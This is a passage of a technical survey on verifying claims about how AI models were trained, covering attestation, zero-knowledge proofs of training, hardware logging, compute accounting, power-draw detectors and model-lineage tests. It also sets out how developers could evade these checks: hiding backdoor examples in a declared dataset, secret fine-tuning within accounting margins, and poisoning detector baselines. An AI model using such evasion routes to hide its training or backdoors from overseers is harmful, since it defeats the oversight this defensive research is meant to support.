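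The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, which had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier can check the record as it arrives, without storing all of it.

### What the record can answer

The record lets a verifier look for a particular text. For every run of L tokens in a batch, the attestor computes

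h = t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

where t₁ to t_L are the tokens' numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. To find out whether the developer used a paper from the pathogen archive, the verifier computes the same hashes for the paper and searches for matches. Changing a comma affects only the runs of tokens that contain it, so the rest still match. A paraphrase would still escape.

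How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer publishes. If the training data, code and weights are all open, Liu and Sharma's system supports both inclusion and exclusion queries. If only the weights are open, it protects against a developer that trained on something undeclared, such as the questions in a benchmark. Exclusion queries, which guard against a developer that falsely claims to have withheld a text, work only when the training data is open too. The system can't certify a model that outsiders can reach only through an online service, because the verifier has to match the final weights to the record. For a closed model such as Claude Opus 5, an auditor would need confidential access to the weights.

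All of this depends on the attestor, because a developer who could copy its secret keys or change its code could sign a false record. Liu and Sharma protected the version they tested with obfuscation, which makes the program hard to understand or alter. They describe some of their other safeguards as best-effort. They had no professional security audit. Instead, they asked a language model, Kimi K3, to forge a valid record, and it failed after eight hours. A cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscated program, but would slow the system down.

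The verifier also has to trust the starting state. Liu and Sharma assume that a developer can't hide much undeclared information there, because the verifier can inspect it. That assumption is reasonable for random weights that the verifier can generate itself, but much less so when the run starts from an earlier model, which may contain an undetectable backdoor.

### Checking training done by someone else

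Three other schemes from 2026 also commit to a chain of checkpoints and re-run a sample. They differ mainly in who re-runs the sample and what counts as a match.

*OVIG* is for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings, and the provider commits to its checkpoints on a blockchain. A committee re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training. At the end of each segment, it compares the gradients (the weight changes computed from a batch of data) at the provider's checkpoint with those at its own. It accepts differences up to three times as large as those from honest replays on various types of GPU. It also checks how the differences are distributed across the weights, because a total could hide a large change to a few of them.

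In tests on the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack on 100 examples never succeeded against this check. A check based on the total distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, stopped every attack when segments were one step long but none when they were 2,000 steps long. Ordinary benchmarks would not have detected such an attack, since in another test the attackers changed all ten answers they targeted while the model's accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

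These results apply only to segments that the committee re-runs. With the recommended settings, it re-runs 25 out of 500, so a single false segment has a 5% chance of being checked. *OVIG* compensates by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee finds a false segment. Under its formula, if cheating were worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $21 million, minus the payment that the provider would also lose. The deposit would be hard to set for a developer hiding a dangerous capability, because the benefit of hiding it is hard to price.

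*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the customer never receives the weights, as when a company fine-tunes a closed model through the model provider's service. Its protocol, AFTune, divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer then chooses blocks to be re-run inside a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor on the provider's side that the provider can't tamper with. The weights stay in the enclave, and the customer sees only the result.

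Small blocks make this possible, because the enclave doesn't have enough memory for the whole model. On two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, training took 11% to 36% longer, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. Storage is a bigger obstacle. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the setting that used the least storage needed 179 gigabytes for 2,048 examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. The customer also has to trust the provider's published hash of the base model as the starting point, so the protocol gives no evidence about how the provider trained that model.

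In SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, one scientist posts a full plan to a public ledger before training a model. A second scientist checks the work by training a separate model to the same plan, comparing statistics from the two runs, and re-running some segments of the first scientist's run. Comparing the statistics revealed strong tampering with the updates, but only re-running segments exposed invented runs that copied genuine statistics. SciCheck wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. A check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because of the second scientist's own run, which would rule out using SciCheck for a large model.

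| Scheme | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters for the attacks, 1 billion for the memorization effect | 1.3% of the training computation, plus re-runs | That the memorization effect is reliable |
| *Training Witnesses* | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time | The attestor and the starting state |
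| *OVIG* | 4 billion parameters, with about 25 million trained in the main tests | 14.3% more computation | Most of the committee, the threshold for differences, and the deterrent effect of the deposit |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 11% to 36% more training time for language models | The enclave and the hash of the base model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | The scientist who does the checking |

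### Frontier models and reinforcement learning

None of these schemes has been tested at the scale of a leading model. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of their system on two GPUs over 100 million tokens. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on at least 100,000 times as much text, and even Olmo 3 needed a cluster of 1,024 chips. More machines mean more interruptions to record and more places where a calculation may not repeat exactly. The schemes also can't detect a separate run on machines the developer never declared.

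The tests did not include reinforcement learning either. Proof-of-training-data does not work for it, because the seed depends on data that mostly doesn't exist when the run begins. OVIG and AFTune similarly assume that the customer supplies the dataset in advance.

*Training Witnesses* is the most promising of these schemes for reinforcement learning, because its attestor records each batch as it arrives and can work with any self-contained training step. If the batch included the model's attempts and their rewards, the record would show which ones went into each update, but not whether the model wrote the attempts or the declared grader gave the rewards. To check these too, the attestor would have to cover text generation, outside tools and grading throughout a long run. Liu and Sharma's system so far covers only the training updates, and they leave other kinds of work to future research.

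## Proving a training run without revealing it

*Training Witnesses* relies on a protected program to record the run accurately. A cryptographic proof could replace that program, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a declared algorithm, run on committed data, produced the committed weights, without revealing anything else about the data or weights. An enclave can attest to the same calculation with far less computation, but the verifier then has to trust the chip.

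The developer publishes commitments to the data D and the final weights W, then proves that it knows a D and a W that match the commitments and satisfy the formula W = T(W₀, D, C, s). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that such a proof system needs. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier learns only that the statement is true. Checking the proof should also take much less work than the original calculation.

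### Turning a training step into equations

The developer first has to write every calculation in the training as equations between whole numbers, which cryptographers call constraints. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y by multiplying w by x. If w is 2, x is 3 and the right answer is 7, one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 looks like this:

| Calculation | Constraint | Value |
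|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = w·x | 6 |
| Error | e = p − y | −1 |
| Gradient | g = e·x | −3 |
| New weight | w′ = w − 0.1·g | 2.3 |

The new weight is not a whole number, so the developer multiplies every value by a scale factor, such as 1,000, and rounds. The weight 2.3 becomes 2,300. The product of two scaled numbers contains the factor twice, so the developer divides by it once and rounds after each multiplication.

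Division is awkward because proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, where rounding has no direct equivalent. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express it as a multiplication in their system, ZkAudit. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies a remainder r such that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

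For 17 divided by 5, b is 3 and r is 9, since 39 = 30 + 9. A developer that claimed the answer was 4 would need r to be −1. Modulo a large prime, −1 is the same as the prime minus one, which is far outside the permitted range. Rounding to the nearest number matters because it raised accuracy on three image classifiers by about 10 percentage points compared with rounding down.

Functions such as exponentials need another method, in which the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public lookup table. Higher precision requires bigger tables, so the time ZkAudit took to prove one training step on one image rose from 48 to 328 seconds as the scale factor went from 4,096 to 32,768. At the higher setting, the classifiers came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinarily trained ones.

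Whole-number arithmetic gives the same sum in any order, so there is no reproduction error to allow for. But GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, so the developer has to train with whole numbers instead, or it will prove a slightly different calculation from the one it ran.

### Making the proof and joining the steps

The developer encodes the values from the training step as polynomials and commits to them. Certain polynomials built from these values are equal if every constraint holds and differ if even one fails. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the verifier compares the polynomials at a random point. With a degree of one million and a 77-digit prime, a false calculation would pass about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. The developer can choose the point by hashing its own commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to take part. Extra random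 terms keep the revealed values from exposing the data or weights.

A training run has many steps, and the weights at the end of one must match those at the start of the next. ZkAudit proves each batch separately, so the number of proofs grows with the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs for successive steps. Each new proof shows that the latest step was correct and that the proof of the earlier steps was valid. The verifier needs only the last proof, which is the same size however long the run is.

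### How far the systems are from a large model

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical system in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple classification method. When Liang and colleagues re-ran it on their own hardware, preparing the commitments took about an hour and making the proof took another ten minutes.

| System | What it proved | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
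|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier, on 16 images | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier, on one image | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 KB per step | 0.01 seconds per step |

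*zkDL* (2023), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reports taking less than a second to prove each training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 examples. That is far faster than Kaizen, but the two systems proved training for different kinds of network, and Kaizen also has to combine each proof with the earlier ones. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither system included softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities.

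Kaizen's proving time can be scaled up to give a rough estimate for a large language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that means applying a weight to a token about 6.3 × 10²⁴ times. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove a training step that applies 10 million weights to each of 16 images, or 160 million applications. If proving time grew in proportion, a single machine would need 1.1 trillion years to prove the Llama training run.

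This estimate treats an image as one token and assumes that the network uses each weight once per image. VGG-11 reuses many of its weights across an image, so Kaizen proves more arithmetic than the estimate assumes. Even if we divide the estimate by 100 to correct for this and run a million machines in parallel, the proof would take about 11,000 years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that the extra work is roughly 500,000 times that of the original training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

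Fine-tuning is easier to prove, especially if the developer freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step of 2,048 tokens, with a final proof of 4.1 megabytes that takes 0.18 seconds to check. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. Doubling the width of the added matrices nearly doubled the proving time. As with AFTune, the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the original weights.

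Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so it can't swap in a different model after seeing them. It then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts. Liang and colleagues added up benchmarks of the separate operations to estimate that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But as with PAC verification, the proof covers only the model's performance, so a model trained on the pathogen archive could still pass.

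### Letting an auditor choose the question

A proof of training becomes more useful if an auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data. ZkAudit allows this as follows.

1. The developer commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. It uses a public source of random numbers to set the order of training.
3. It trains from random weights, or from a public model, and proves each step.
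4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a function F. The developer computes F(data, weights) and returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

In one test, F compared every training image with a copyright holder's image. It used features extracted by a neural network, so it could also find altered copies, which comparing hashes would miss. Auditing 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. At the same price per item, checking a billion documents would cost about $100 million.

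Some questions about a model can be answered from a sample. To check whether a recommendation system was hiding a film, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the film's rank. An estimate within 5 percentage points needed 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one within 1 point needed 14,979 and cost $10.59. Checking how the system would have behaved with different training cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove two training runs.

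The developer has to agree to each question. It would presumably refuse a function that printed the training data, but a long series of narrower questions could also reveal a lot. The auditor has to decide exactly what counts as a match before asking. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, which many developers of leading models also treat as confidential.

### Proving that training followed a rule

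Some claims are about a rule that the developer followed at every step. Confidential-DPproof, which Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, proves that training met a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

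Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including someone's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

The usual training algorithm achieves this in two stages. It shortens each example's update if it exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the updates. With a limit of 1, for example, it divides an update of length 4 by 4. A proof has to cover both stages for every batch and show that the noise was random, since a developer that chose its own noise could pick values with almost no effect.

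Differential privacy is a useful comparison for safety claims because no test of the finished weights can establish that a model was trained with it. The same weights could come from a run that followed the privacy rule or from one that broke it, so the verifier needs evidence about the training procedure.

Producing that evidence is slow even for tiny models. According to Liang and colleagues, Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a logistic regression model with 41,000 weights. The auditor had to stay online throughout and received no proof that it could pass on to anyone else.

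A developer could prove in the same way that it followed a safety rule, if it could write the rule as an exact calculation. For example, it might promise to give zero reward to every answer that a named classifier flags as dangerous. The proof would have to cover both the training update and the classifier's calculation for every answer.

### A proposal for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could become practical for the largest models if the verifier checked only samples of the calculation. They also aim to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually perform. Their method splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and adds constraints that reproduce the GPU's rounding. They estimate that each multiplication and addition would need about 90 constraints.

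The developer first commits to its data, its starting weights, a private description of the model and training procedure, and any rules it promises to follow. The auditor picks random documents from the committed data, and the developer proves one full training step on them. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, while separate devices hash the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks parts of the run to check. The developer repeats those calculations on its GPUs and proves that the results are correct and match the hashes.

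Checking every entry in every matrix would still take far too much computation, so the proof covers 4,605 random entries from most of the matrix products. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰, by the same formula as for random replays.

With this sampling, proving one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving a run of 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training cost of $100 million. The paper therefore suggests proving only 10 steps in full and making 10,600 smaller checks, for a total of $326,000. Even if every check fell on a different step, 89% of the steps would go unchecked. The devices on the network could reveal an extra training step by detecting more traffic than the declared steps produce. A developer that put backdoor examples into a single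 declared step would probably escape detection, as it would under random replay.

The method is better suited to rules that a developer could break only on a large scale. Each proof would include a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and would fail if the total exceeded the declared limit. If a developer secretly doubled its training data, about half the steps would use undeclared documents, so checking seven random steps would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step. By one estimate, checks of this kind could enforce a limit on computing power for $15,000 to $25,000. Other rules could forbid a reinforcement learning phase or limit the share of documents that a public classifier flags.

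They put the total cost at 2% to 10% of the training budget, most of it for making the training deterministic. On a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, they measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from deterministic training. Most of the other figures are estimates, and nobody has built the complete system. The authors expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems.

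They think the riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation of weight updates, in native floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen proved it for a network with 10 million weights, but only in whole-number arithmetic. If there is a fundamental obstacle to proving it in floating-point, they would have to redesign the protocol. Faulty hardware could also cause false alarms, because a single silent calculation error looks the same as tampering. They expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

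The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Covering reinforcement learning would require a developer to commit to the random seeds and the grader, then prove that the model wrote the logged attempts. The authors recommend starting with graders that follow fixed rules, such as running a program's tests. Without this extension, the design can't confirm that a developer used a safety-related reward.

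### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if it were practical for a developer to prove every step of its training, a verifier would know that the committed data produced the weights but might not know what the data contained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes the same limit for programs that fetch information from the web. Cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report was right. Similarly, a signature on a manifest can show who signed it, but not that its entries are accurate.

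A developer could commit to a file labelled "safety conversations" in which a few hundred answers plant a backdoor, then produce a valid proof that it trained on that file. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data. An auditor could ask the developer to run a function that searches the hidden file for harmful examples, but someone has to know how to write that function. Writing it would be especially hard for data like the number lists in *Subliminal Learning*, which showed no visible sign of the traits they passed on.

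## Using hardware to confirm what was run, and that nothing else was

Attestation is an alternative to a cryptographic proof of training and takes less computation. The hardware signs a statement about which code it ran and on which inputs, and the verifier must trust the chip and its maker. But the statement covers only the machine that signed it, so the verifier needs other evidence that the developer did no further training elsewhere.

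### How attestation works

The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. A training job then goes as follows.

1. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs, from the firmware up to the training program. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The chip adds each measurement to a hash chain and keeps the latest value in a register that software cannot set directly.
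3. The training program adds hashes of its settings and data, and at the end a hash of the final weights.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with a random number from the verifier, which stops the developer from reusing an old statement.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the register with the value that the approved software, declared data and published weights should produce.

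AICert, the prototype that Aguirre and Millet describe, uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip already in most servers, to measure the machine's software. It then issues a certificate that ties the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. In 2024 it worked only for fine-tuning on data publicly available online, using machines rented from Microsoft Azure. No third party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data or a poisoned starting model.

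A correct measurement shows which program ran, but someone still has to read the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of "training" code that skips the training and overwrites the weights with others computed in advance, which it reads from a file labelled as data. As a defence, the verifier could insist that the code has the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient at step i and u is a short update rule. The verifier would check the gradients with its own code. The developer could then smuggle in finished weights only by disguising them as ordinary training steps.

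### Training on protected GPUs

A Trusted Platform Module records which software started, but it does not protect the computer's memory afterwards. Confidential computing adds that protection by running the program in an enclave that the machine's operator can't read or alter. On current systems, the main processor and the GPU each sign a report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass verification.

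Confidential computing slows text generation on a single GPU only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured an overhead below 7% for most queries on NVIDIA's H100. Training a large model is harder to protect because many GPUs exchange weight updates at every step. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, while its successor, Blackwell, encrypts both.

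Early estimates suggested that protection would slow training considerably. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) emulated the encryption because NVIDIA had not yet released software for protected training on several GPUs. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. If n GPUs exchange their updates in k rounds, each step needs 4k(n − 1) encryption and authentication operations, which came to 1,704 for that model. Using fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to about three times.

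The protection slows training much less on Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. With it on, training took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. With 8-bit numbers, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer. Nearly all the extra time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs.

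Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single machine, so they did not measure how much confidential mode slows traffic between machines. In that mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so the traffic has to take a slower route through the main processor. The slowdown could be large for a cluster like the one that trained Olmo 3.

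### When the developer owns the machines

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on enclaves of this kind. Manufacturers designed confidential computing mainly to protect customers from whoever runs the machines. A developer whose training claim is being checked may run the machines itself and have months of private access to them. If the developer extracts a signing key, it can sign a convincing statement about a training run that never took place.

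In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumed that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Attestation from a developer's own uninspected machines can therefore expose honest mistakes but is weak evidence against determined deception. It is stronger evidence if an independent company owns the machines, or if inspectors have checked them and cameras monitor them afterwards.

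### Chips that log what they train

Shavit proposes making every chip keep a record, to cover the developer's other chips too. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, while its hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because the developer could otherwise swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

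For every hash, the developer must later produce the matching weights and a training log that leads to them. The verifier checks the log with methods like proof-of-learning, so the check inherits their weaknesses. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips to catch a developer that disables the logging or conceals a chip's records.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose a developer owns C chips and uses N of them for a forbidden run lasting T days, and each chip takes f snapshots a day on average. The chance that one inspected chip holds evidence is

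q = (N/C)(1 − e^(−fT))

and the chance of finding at least one such chip in a series of inspections follows from the same formula as for random replays. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would keep some 3,800 H100 chips busy for 30 days at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot every ten days, q is about 3.6%. The verifier then needs about 63 inspections a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which took about a thirtieth of the computation, Shavit calculates that it would need some 24,300 a year.

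These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation. Small runs might still show up in the logs of working chips. A day of secret fine-tuning on 1,000 chips would leave about 100 snapshots that the developer would have to explain, unless it had disabled the logging.

Sampling also requires a register of who owns which chips. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them, but hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Software can check a registered chip's rough location by timing its replies to messages, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as feasible in the near term. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer GPUs could also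 be used to break an agreement.

### Comparing declared work with capacity

Chips without logging firmware can still support compute accounting. The verifier works out how much the known chips could have done and checks that the declared jobs used nearly all of it. One version described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses the formula

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

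where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would account for 26.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. If the developer actually reached 41%, it needed only 25.7 million and had more than 600,000 left for something else. Utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day alone.

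An account accurate to 1% would therefore be good, but 1% of this run is 3.8 × 10²³ operations. At six operations per weight per token, training the full model on one more token takes 2.43 × 10¹² operations, so the margin is enough to train it on another 156 billion tokens.

| Secret training of the 405-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Times it fits into the 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 research papers of 10,000 tokens | 1 billion | 156 |
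| 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 10 million | 15,600 |
| 250 documents that plant a backdoor, 1,000 tokens each | 250,000 | 625,000 |

To detect the 10,000 conversations, the verifier would need to account for compute to within about one part in 1.6 million. The margin could also hide a lot of reinforcement learning. If generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, the margin could fit nearly 2,900 steps, each with 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens. Fewer would fit into 1% of the chip time, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Compute accounting can therefore help rule out a second pretraining run, but not a secret round of fine-tuning that changes how the model behaves.

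The developer can also declare work it never did. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations that it skipped in the real run. The verifier can check for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but finding useless calculations in the code is harder.

### Measuring electricity and network traffic

Sensors outside the chip give the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's records or the chip's own security. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained the detector only on permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and it flagged anything else, so the verifier did not have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

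The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within periods of permitted text generation. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector failed when the operator corrupted the recordings that defined permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a sample of permitted work would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that sample raised the threshold enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. The detector still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

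The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. None of the permitted work was training. In a data center where training is allowed, secret fine-tuning would presumably draw current much like declared fine-tuning of the same model, because changing the training text hardly changes the calculations. A current probe is therefore better at showing that a facility only runs finished models than at showing which data a developer trained on.

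Measuring a whole facility takes fewer sensors. Training repeats the same cycle at every step, which gives its power use a regular rhythm that ordinary use of a model lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for this rhythm in the facility's total power supply, but finds that power equipment could remove this rhythm by suppressing a narrow band of frequencies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computation consistent with a given power record.

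Devices on the network could record the data that chips exchange, and the verifier could compare that data with the declared job. These devices could be fitted to existing chips, but researchers have not yet worked out how to use the traffic to show that a cluster ran only that job. A device between servers would also miss fine-tuning that fits inside one server.

### What states could verify

Verification between states has to work even if a government helps to hide a violation. In the broadest assessment so far, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so the checks would have to cover small sites too.

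Their design relies on a neutral data center that the states build and guard together. Each developer's machines produce commitments to the code, data and weights they use, either through confidential computing or through devices that commit to all network traffic. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral data center. Computers there check them against the commitments, run the verifier's tests and release only the results. This way, a regulator could keep its tests secret and the developer its data.

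Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work, but that new features inside AI chips would take several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could get around either kind until research advances substantially. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed attestation of AI workloads, proof-of-training and on-chip metering as needing research and development. The mechanisms it rated most feasible were mostly for monitoring and administration.

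Employees may know about secret training that no sensor would pick up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular private visits by relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. If everyone attends for the same length of time, the developer can't tell who reported something. Large projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might speak up, but a short round of fine-tuning may need only a few loyal people.

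### Matching the verified model to the one in use

A developer could pass every check on its training and then give users a different model. Aguirre and Millet warn that users would have no way to tell. To rule this out, the verified run has to end with a published hash of the final weights, and the developer has to show that its service uses those weights.

An enclave can confirm which weights were run in each conversation. It hashes the weights as it loads them, then signs a statement containing the hash and a fresh encryption key. The user's software compares the hash with the published one and encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can read it. Asad and Grunseid found that running models in enclaves on Blackwell GPUs reduced throughput by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software.

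The hashes will often differ even when the developer is honest, because developers commonly compress a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits each before serving it, which produces a different file. The developer then has to attest the conversion too, or let the verifier repeat it. The enclave's statement should also cover the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, any filters, and the code that decides which model answers, because all of these can change what users see.

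If there is no enclave, the verifier can re-run a random sample of real conversations on the committed weights. If the developer sends one request in 1,000 to another model, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. If the other model handles only a topic that comes up once in a million requests, the verifier would need a sample of about three million for the same chance. Comparing the text alone might not reveal the switch, since a lightly fine-tuned copy of the committed model will often give the same answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could also require the intermediate results of the calculation to match.

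## Testing a claim from the finished model alone

A verifier often has no training log, no proof and no access to the developer's hardware. It must then work from the finished weights or, if those are secret, from the model's answers. Such tests can show convincingly that one known model descends from another, but they are less reliable for checking claims about training data.

### Testing whether two models are related

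Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so comparing two models' weights is the obvious way to check whether one was derived from the other. Comparing their outputs is less reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' next-token probabilities and found that CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did.

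Their test relies on the fact that a network's hidden units have no natural order. A hidden unit is one of the thousands of intermediate values that a layer calculates, each with its own row of weights. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. The random starting weights therefore determine which unit takes which role, and fine-tuning normally leaves the units where they are. For each layer, the test works as follows.

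1. It measures how similar each unit's weights in the first model are to those of every unit in the second.
2. It pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It checks whether the pairs are in the same order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
4. It calculates a p-value, the probability that two independent models would agree at least this closely.

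Ten units would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these units. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models was Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-values for the unrelated pairs were spread out as chance would predict. The test also raised no false alarm for two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

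The verifier can choose the false-positive rate. If it treats a p-value below 0.001 as a match, it will wrongly flag one in 1,000 independent models, whatever data the models were trained on. Related pairs have p-values so far below 0.001 that the verifier could lower the threshold to 10⁻²⁰ and still detect them, while almost never accusing an honest developer.

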